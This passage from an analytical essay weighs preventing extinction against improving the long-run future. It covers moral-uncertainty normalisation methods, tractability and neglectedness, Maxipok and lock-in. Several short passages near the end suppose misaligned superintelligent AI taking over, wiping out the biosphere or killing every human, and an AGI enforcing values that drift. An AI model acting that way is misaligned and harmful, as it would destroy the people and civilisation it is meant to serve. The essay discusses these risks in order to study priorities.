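| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98.01 |

The ratio within each case is the same as before, but the ratio of expected gains is now 116.71/0.41, or about 285.

Whether 12.4 or 285 is correct depends on why *F* differs between the cases. If *F* is low in the third case because people there are less likely to aim for the best future, and that future is just as good as in the other cases, then 12.4 is correct. If *F* is low because the best future is much better than we thought, while ordinary surviving futures are as good as before, then there is far more to gain in the third case and 285 is correct.

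If we are sure of our moral theory, we can settle this by measuring every case in the same unit, such as happy lives. But if *F* differs because we are unsure which theory is correct, the theories may not share a unit.

### The two-envelopes problem

The difficulty resembles the two-envelope puzzle. One of two sealed envelopes contains twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain half or twice as much as yours, which averages to 1.25 times as much, so it seems you should switch. But after switching, you could use the same argument to justify switching back.

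Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* gives a moral version of the two envelopes problem. We can spare either one human or two elephants from temporary pain, and we assume for simplicity that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. We think there is a 50% chance that every animal's pain counts the same and a 50% chance that pain counts in proportion to the number of neurons. If sparing the human is worth 1, sparing the elephants is worth either 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25, so we should help the elephants. But if sparing the elephants is worth 1, sparing the human is worth either 0.5 or 2, which also averages 1.25, so we should help the human.

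The problem has a solution when the uncertainty is factual. Suppose we know that happiness depends on a particular kind of brain activity, and we have measured it in humans but not in elephants. The human's happiness is then fixed at 1, and the two elephants' expected happiness is 1.25. The comparison favors the elephants whether we start from them or from the human, because it uses actual amounts of happiness instead of relative ones.

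No measurement can establish how a unit of value on one moral theory compares with a unit on another. Multiplying all of a theory's values by 1,000 leaves its ranking of every gamble unchanged. If we do this to the theory that counts neurons, sparing the human is worth 500.5 on average and sparing the elephants 251, so the answer changes from sparing the elephants to sparing the human.

This also affects how much weight to give suffering. In another of Reducing Suffering's examples, a traditional utilitarian thinks a man experienced ten times as much happiness as suffering, while a negative utilitarian thinks he experienced ten times as much suffering as happiness. The negative utilitarian therefore gives suffering 100 times as much weight relative to happiness. If we give the two views equal credence and hold the value of happiness fixed, suffering gets on average 50.5 times the weight the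 traditional utilitarian gives it. If we hold the badness of suffering fixed instead, it gets about 2 times that weight. MacAskill's draft range of 4 to 10 also allows for moral uncertainty, so we would need to know how he compared the theories before relying on it.

### Combining three theories

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with three utilitarian theories, each with a credence of one third:

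| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The obvious method is to average each row. Common-sense utopia is then worth (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.53, and the value ratio is about 1.9. This assumes that the step from extinction to a best feasible future is equally large on every theory. We could instead assume that the step from extinction to common-sense utopia is equally large, worth 0.8 on each. The best feasible future is then worth 8,000 on the unbounded theory and 1 on the others, which averages about 2,667. Dividing that by 0.8 gives a value ratio of about 3,300. Both calculations use the same credences and the same ranking of the options within each theory.

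To show what is at stake in practice, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one:

| Option | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The calculations below treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst. They compare four ways of putting the theories on a common scale, which philosophers call normalising them.

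**Extinction to best.** Using the values in the first table, the safety-focused option is worth 0.53 and the upside-focused one −333. The theory that is bounded only above determines this result, because a 10% chance of dystopia subtracts 1,000 units on that theory. The safety-focused option is worth more as long as our credence in that theory is above about 0.02%, with the rest split equally between the other two theories.

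Range normalization makes the distance from the worst future to the best equal on every theory by dividing the values on the first two theories by 2 and those on the third by 10,001. Dystopia no longer outweighs everything else, and the upside-focused option wins narrowly, by 0.17 to 0.14.

**Variance normalization** makes the standard deviation of value equal on every theory, across some fixed distribution of possible outcomes. Moorhouse and MacAskill report almost a tie, with the safety-focused option slightly ahead, but the result depends on the distribution. Suppose the best future has a 1% chance, and most of the remaining probability is split equally between extinction and common-sense utopia. If the worst future has a 0.04% chance, both options are worth about 0.80. If it has a 1% chance, the upside-focused option is worth 1.55 and the safety-focused option 0.72. If it has a 0.01%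 chance, the upside-focused option is worse than extinction.

**Pairwise comparison.** We can also compare theories two at a time, using something they seem to agree on. There is no limit to how bad things can be on either the unbounded theory or the one bounded only above, so Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that bad things are equally bad on both. The two bounded theories agree about good things, so the step from extinction to the best future should be equally large on both. Linking the three theories in this way multiplies all the values on the unbounded theory by 10,000. The upside-focused option is then worth about 1,667 and the safety-focused one about 167. If we split the rest of our credence equally between the other two theories, the upside-focused option is better whenever our credence in the unbounded theory is above about 8%.

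The scale ratio changes just as much. In an earlier example, *S* is 0.8, one surviving future in a thousand is a best feasible one, and the rest are common-sense utopias. The scale ratio is then about 3,600 on the unbounded theory and 1 on each bounded theory. Combining the expected gains across all three theories gives a ratio of about 3.5 if we normalise from extinction to best, 6 by range, 21 by variance (with the 0.04% distribution) and 3,200 by pairwise comparison. Flourishing is the larger problem under all four methods, but we can't determine from the forecasts whether it is a few times larger or thousands of times larger.

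### Choosing a method

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject normalising by any two fixed outcomes, such as extinction and the best future, because the result depends on the size of the universe we can affect. In the 1920s, astronomers began to discover that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone normalising by range would then have had to cut the unbounded theory's weight in ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been. It would be absurd for a theory to lose nearly all its influence because there turned out to be more to gain.

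Range normalisation can also give a tiny credence far too much influence. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Sophie, who can save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If the two theories are given the same range, the lie is as bad on the second as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, and she shouldn't lie even if her credence in the second is only 0.000001%.

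Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour variance normalisation because they want theories with equal credence to have equal influence on what we choose. A theory that rates all options equally has no influence, so they measure a theory's influence by its distance from one like that. If we treat each option as a dimension and measure the distance in a straight line, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the values the theory assigns to the options. Theories then have equal influence when their variances are equal. Other ways of measuring distance support other methods, including range normalisation, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that the straight-line measure isn't obviously correct.

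Variance normalisation can handle the discovery about the universe if we fix the distribution before looking at any evidence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use a person's fundamental prior, the credences she would have before learning anything. But few people could say whether their own prior gives the worst future a 1% or a 0.01% chance, and in the example above that difference reverses the decision.

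The pairwise method relies on a judgement about what the theories have in common, and such judgements can conflict. In the three-theory example, we could just as well assume that the unbounded and bounded theories assign the same value to common-sense utopia relative to extinction. That fits the pairwise scale fairly well, because common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the unbounded theory and 0.8 on the others. But if we assume they assign the same value to the best feasible future, the unbounded theory loses its factor of 10,000.

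How we put average and total utilitarianism on a common scale can determine which one guides our decisions about population. If we assume that they assign the same value to a world with one person, almost every real decision follows total utilitarianism, even when we have much more credence in average utilitarianism, whereas if we assume that they assign the same value to worlds with 10^100 people, almost every decision follows average utilitarianism.

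### Whether the highest stakes should decide

The argument for letting high-stakes theories dominate starts from an ordinary judgement about risk. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) considers a person who has slightly more credence in one theory than in another. Her first option is worth 5 on the theory she favours and 1 on the other, and her second is worth 4 on both. Compared with the second option, the first gains one unit if she is right and loses three if she is wrong, so the second seems better. By the same reasoning, someone who gives a linear view a one-in-three chance should worry about losing nearly everything that could matter on that view.

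It is also odd to say that this treats the other theories unfairly, because a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. If little is at stake on a theory, an accurate comparison should reflect that. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded theory under both variance normalisation and pairwise comparison, the two methods they find most plausible. They conclude that unbounded theories should have the most influence when every option is better than extinction, although they avoid strong conclusions about how to compare theories.

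Gustafsson objects that comparing three units with one only makes sense if the units are the same size. Moral theories typically don't specify how to convert their units into another theory's, so the claim that more is at stake on the linear view may only reflect how we wrote down the numbers. This is the two-envelopes problem again, and it seems to be a decisive reason not to treat any particular ratio as a discovery about value.

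Letting the highest stakes decide also gives too much power to theories we barely believe. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' example, someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but gives the remaining 0.0001% to a theory on which a lie is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If the theories agree on the value of a life, she would have to refuse to tell a lie that would save billions of people. Moorhouse and MacAskill face a similar problem with views on which value grows faster than resources. They set these views aside as very implausible, but a small credence in them could outweigh a large credence in the linear view if higher stakes bring more influence.

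Moorhouse and MacAskill mention another reply in a footnote. Before learning what the world is like, someone with an unbounded view would want to save that view's influence for worlds where people could create far more value than we can, perhaps even an infinite amount. The unbounded view should then have very little influence on what we do in our world.

Refusing to compare theories causes problems too. Gustafsson imagines someone who has equal credence in two theories and is about to learn something that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, though she doesn't know which. She will then face a choice like the one above. If she always follows the theory she finds more likely, she can expect 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4, whichever theory is true. If she always takes the other option, she gets 4, so her rule makes her worse off by the standards of both theories. Gustafsson argues that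 variance normalisation and other methods that avoid direct comparisons can fail in the same way.

Some philosophers would replace the average with methods modeled on how groups make decisions. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats the theories like members of a society whose welfare we must combine, and proposes methods that stop high-stakes theories from dominating. Reducing Suffering favors a moral parliament, in which factions representing the theories bargain and divide resources. These methods can help someone decide how to spend a budget, but they don't give common-sense utopia a single value on the scale from 0 to 1.

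Substantial credence in linear views is a good reason to take the largest futures seriously, but it doesn't determine whether to multiply the gains on those views by 1, 4 or 10,000 before adding them to the gains on other views.

### How to report an estimate

Anyone who publishes an estimate of this kind should first report each pair of *S* and *F*, its probability, and the expected gains from guaranteeing survival and from perfecting the surviving futures. The gains are easy to interpret even when their ratio isn't. If *S* is 0.8 and *F* is −0.01, for example, guaranteeing survival gains −0.002 and perfecting the surviving futures gains 0.808, but the ratio is −404. Health economists have a similar problem with uncertain ratios, and *Net Health Benefits* argues that confidence intervals around them are inappropriate in many situations.

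We should also state the estimate's unit, meaning whatever we assume to be worth the same in every case or on every theory. If more than one unit is reasonable, we should repeat the calculation with each and publish the range of ratios instead of a single one.

If the three pairs at the start are given equal probabilities, a report might read: "If a best feasible future is worth 1 in every case, guaranteeing survival gains 0.059 in expectation and perfecting the surviving futures gains 0.736, so flourishing is about 12 times as large a problem as survival. If instead an average surviving future is worth the same in every case, flourishing is about 285 times as large a problem. The ratios for the separate pairs range from 1.9 to 9,801."

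## Using the ratio to choose between preventing catastrophe and improving the future

A scale ratio of 100 means that solving 1% of the flourishing problem would do 100 times as much good as solving 1% of the survival problem. It doesn't tell us what either would cost. To compare what an extra dollar or worker would achieve, Owen Cotton-Barratt's framework multiplies three quantities:

good per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

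Scale is the good done by solving 1% of the problem, and tractability is the share of the problem that 1% more resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar or person increases the resources. If ten people work on one problem and 1,000 on another, adding one person increases the resources for the first by 10% and for the second by 0.1%, so the first is 100 times as neglected.

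### How neglected flourishing is

Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. Its main reason is that most people don't want to die, so they will pay to prevent extinction once they believe the danger is real. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies would be worth over $1 trillion to Americans. Forethought doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but it thinks there is a large latent demand for preventing extinction. Few people care as much about whether distant star systems are put to their best use.

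The trillion-dollar figure is weak evidence. Toby Tremlett, who hosted the 2025 online discussion *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, objected there that the government uses the $10 million figure for much smaller trade-offs, so we can't extrapolate from it to extinction. Still, the argument only requires that people care more about their own survival than about other galaxies.

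How neglected flourishing is also depends on whose work we count. In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who works for Forethought, counts about ten people who specifically aim at a near-best long-run future. But a commenter in the forum's *Discussion Thread* pointed out that nearly every political movement is trying to steer humanity somewhere better. Derek Shiller replied that these movements mostly assume the world will work as it has for the past fifty years, and that far fewer people are planning for one transformed by AI. That seems right, but it means that only some of the work on flourishing is neglected. For example, many people work on preventing autocracy, but few work on preventing coups that rely on AI.

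Some of this work may also meet resistance. Tyler John, another participant in the symposium, roughly described changes to humanity's long-run path as long-term power grabs by people with particular values. Powerful people already compete for control of the present, so he thinks the most neglected opportunities are changes that don't redistribute power until much later. In the other thread, Ozzie Gooen worried that much of this work is zero-sum, because capturing 5% more of the universe for utilitarian aims leaves 5% less for everyone else.

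### How tractable it is

MacAskill and Trammell say that if the case for flourishing fails, it probably fails on tractability. Latent demand for survival makes it less neglected but also easier to work on, because warning people about a danger they already fear is easier than persuading them to care about something new. Some improvements would also go against the interests of people alive today, who may not want AI systems to have welfare rights even if those systems should have them. A single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or fund research on germ-killing lamps, whereas rules for AI rights or space settlement need laws, and often treaties.

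Early work on governing deep space may also turn out to be irrelevant, because these questions will arise late in the development of AI, when much more AI labour will be available to answer them. New fields also take years to become productive. Forethought therefore thinks the most neglected kinds of work look better if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at least three years away.

Its best reason for optimism is that work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens seemed nearly hopeless a decade ago, when there was hardly anywhere to work or donate, and now there are dozens of organisations. But these two successes were chosen after the fact. To know how often hopeless-looking fields become tractable, we would also have to count the ones that stayed hopeless.

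Several forum members shared these doubts. Buck thought improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. Bella and Linch also gave tractability as their main reason for favouring work on preventing extinction. Zach Stein-Perlman was optimistic about the very best projects but expected most of the work people would actually do to be confused or doomed.

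Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful, and wouldn't be surprised if a concerted research effort raised the chance of a near-best future by a few percentage points. In the post's model, the risk of extinction is 10%, a surviving future has a 10% chance of being near-best, and other surviving futures are worth 1% as much. Eliminating extinction risk would then do as much good as raising the chance of a near-best future by about 1.2 percentage points. The post gives 1.9, which doesn't follow from its inputs. An increase of a few percentage points would therefore do more good than eliminating extinction risk, but the post offers no evidence that research could achieve it.

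### What would cancel a ratio of 100

If the two problems were equally neglected, flourishing would have to be 100 times less tractable to cancel a scale ratio of 100. If flourishing is more neglected, it would have to be even less tractable. The table also includes a ratio of about 12, which comes from averaging the gains in Forethought's three cases.

| How much more neglected flourishing is | Gap in tractability that cancels a ratio of 12 | Gap that cancels a ratio of 100 |
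|---|---|---|
| Equally neglected | 12 times | 100 times |
| 10 times | 120 times | 1,000 times |
| 100 times | 1,200 times | 10,000 times |

Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival, so that tractability and neglectedness "approximately cancel out". Taken literally, its figures imply that an extra dollar spent on flourishing is 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as one spent on survival, but it concludes only that flourishing is "at least in the same ballpark of priority". The ratio of 12 fits that cautious conclusion better, because an extra dollar for flourishing is then only 1.2 times as valuable under the least favourable combination of estimates.

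A 1,000-fold gap in tractability may seem implausibly large. Forethought argues that problems that seem at all tractable are often within a factor of about 100 of each other. It assumes that each doubling of resources solves a fixed share of a problem, typically about 10%. For a problem 1,000 times less tractable than a typical one, a doubling would solve only 0.01%.

But if only ten people work on flourishing, a doubling adds only ten more. With *S* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.1, solving 0.01% of the problem does as much good as lowering the total risk of existential catastrophe from 20% to about 19.93%. That would be impressive for ten people, so we can't rule out a gap of 1,000 times just because the number is large.

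### Judging a single action

We don't need the scale ratio to evaluate a particular action if we can estimate what it does to survival and to the value of surviving. Forethought compares each action *x* with a baseline *b* in which we waste the time or money. *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the action's overall impact is P_x K_x − P_b K_b. Adding and subtracting P_x K_b gives

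overall impact = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The two terms are the existential and trajectory impacts described earlier. The strong world government ends a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but makes the future 5% worse, so expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95.

Maxipok depends only on *P*, so it still favours the world government. That would be the right choice if the risk of extinction from bioterrorism were above 5%. At 10%, for example, refusing the government would give an expected value of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for accepting it. The rule is reliable in every case only if *K* is about the same whatever we do. That would be true under Dichotomy, on which almost every future is either nearly worthless or about equally good.

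The division into two kinds of impact is partly a convention. Suppose an action raises *P* from 0.5 to 1 and *K* from 0.1 to 1. Forethought's formula gives an existential impact of 0.05 and a trajectory impact of 0.90. If we apply the change in *K* first, the two impacts are 0.50 and 0.45. The total is 0.95 either way, so we should choose between actions by their totals.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that the example doesn't refute Bostrom, because a rule of thumb isn't true or false and should be judged by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules people might follow. This is a good reply, since no real government would know that its decision made all future civilisation exactly 5% worse. Another commenter thought Maxipok would be easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they are much less likely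 to agree on which values should last forever.

Forethought proposes that we work instead on "grand challenges", events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If *S* is 0.8 and *F* is 0.1, a 0.1% change requires *S* to change by 0.08 percentage points or *F* by 0.01 percentage points. Nobody can measure effects that small, so this rule would be harder to apply than Maxipok.

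### Why lasting effects matter

Maxipok could also be right if attempts to improve *K* never last. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers a useful way to picture this. He draws a curve of the value humanity produces at each moment, *v*(*t*), from now until its end at time τ. The total value of the future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt = average value per year × τ

This requires that we can add up value across time, so it doesn't fit a theory that caps the total value of history. We can still add up value this way if there are diminishing returns to population at any one time.

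An "enhancement" makes every future moment better by the same proportion. Reducing near-term existential risk has the same effect on expected value. For example, raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% increases the expected value of the future by 1.25%, as would making every future moment 1.25% better.

Bringing progress forward is worth much less, because it shifts the curve to the left without raising it. If humanity's end date stays fixed, the gain is roughly the number of years gained times the difference between the final and present value per year. For a civilisation that lasts a million years and spends most of them at a high, steady level of value, arriving a year early is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one in a million. If the end also comes a year early, the only effect is to lose a year at today's level.

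An enhancement can be as valuable as survival only if it is permanent and wouldn't have happened anyway. Suppose a reform makes the world 1% better for 1,000 years of a billion-year future. If the world's value would otherwise stay constant over time, the reform adds only a millionth as much value as a permanent 1% improvement. Ord considers these conditions a serious challenge for many proposed enhancements. Agriculture, for example, arose independently in at least five places, so its first inventors probably only made it happen sooner. Preventing an existential catastrophe meets the conditions much more easily, because such a catastrophe is irreversible by definition.

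### Washing out and lock-in

In the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised the same objection, that extinction is permanent but changes to values and institutions may not last. Bentham's Bulldog illustrates the worry with cavemen, who would have wasted their time trying to improve the far future. Forum member NickLaing asked for examples of future-focused work from twenty years ago that still matters. Early AI safety research may be one, but its main aim was human survival.

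MacAskill replied that lock-in this century, through AI-enforced institutions or permanent ownership of star systems, is quite a bit more likely than extinction. A change that doesn't last could still matter by influencing a later lock-in. For example, rules about digital minds or asteroid mining might set precedents. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he hadn't thought much about it.

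Even if lock-in is as likely as extinction, improvements may not last often enough. In the symposium, MacAskill put the chance that intelligent life from Earth passes the point of no return for extinction this century at roughly 1–5%. Suppose improvements last only if lock-in happens this century. We then have to multiply the gain from flourishing by the chance of lock-in:

| Chance of lock-in this century | Scale ratio, starting from 36 |
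|---|---|
| 50% | 18 |
| 20% | 7.2 |
| 5% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 0.36 |

Lock-in would also have to be extremely reliable. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggested that an AGI enforcing fixed values would keep learning, and that its concepts might shift until the same words meant something different. If the AGI had a 0.01% chance of losing its original values each century, they would last a million years on average, a thousandth of a billion-year future. The improvement could still outlast the AGI's values, but that would need an explanation.

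Rejecting lock-in doesn't justify Maxipok, however. If only extinction has lasting effects, we should maximise the chance that a civilisation descended from ours survives, whatever it is like. Forethought points out that preventing AI takeover would then no longer be a priority, because the AI systems could carry on that civilisation even if they killed every human.

A permanent change could also be a mistake. Tremlett noted that visions of the future he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him now, whereas under most moral frameworks we should prevent extinction. Kenneth Diao answered that if our values are that unreliable, the future may be bad too, which also weakens the case for ensuring survival. Forethought's proposals partly avoid the problem by delaying irreversible decisions, for example with treaties that expire unless countries renew them.

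### When the risk of catastrophe is high

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told the symposium that misaligned superintelligent AI has about a 90% chance of wiping out the biosphere this century unless a global moratorium prevents it. He believes many people who favour flourishing would change their minds if they thought extinction within five years was more likely than not. The table shows how the scale ratio changes as the risk rises.

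| Chance of not surviving | Scale ratio when *F* is 0.1 | Scale ratio when *F* is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | 12 |
| 50% | 9 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.47 | 0.16 |

On scale alone, a 50% risk doesn't make survival the larger problem, and at 90% the two are equal if *F* is 0.1. But Colbourn's five-year deadline would also make flourishing less tractable, since a field that needs a decade to become useful would miss it. If *F* is 0.1 and the risk is 50%, survival takes priority when flourishing's disadvantage in tractability is more than nine times its advantage in neglectedness.

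A high estimate of the risk doesn't always favour survival so strongly, because how much prevention can achieve depends on why the risk is high. If AI is dangerous mainly because companies are racing, an agreement to slow down could achieve a lot. If controlling superintelligent AI is nearly impossible, technical work on control may achieve very little, although a ban could still help. High risk also tends to go with badly run worlds, which makes the futures we rescue less valuable.

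At the other extreme, Fin Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth goes extinct this century at well below 1%. Part of his disagreement with Colbourn is about what counts as extinction. Moorhouse was using the debate's definition, under which humanity's AI successors could count as survivors, while Colbourn expects those successors to have no moral value. Someone can therefore accept Moorhouse's figure and still think preventing AI takeover is the most urgent task, because under that definition the task counts as work on flourishing rather than survival.

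Robi Rahman argued for dealing with survival first because dangerous technologies are likely to be most dangerous soon after their invention, and if we get through that period, we will have time to improve the future. He also raised the best objection to his argument, which is that superintelligent AI might permanently set humanity's values during the same few years in which it threatens our survival. Anyone who had put off work on flourishing until the danger passed would then be too late.
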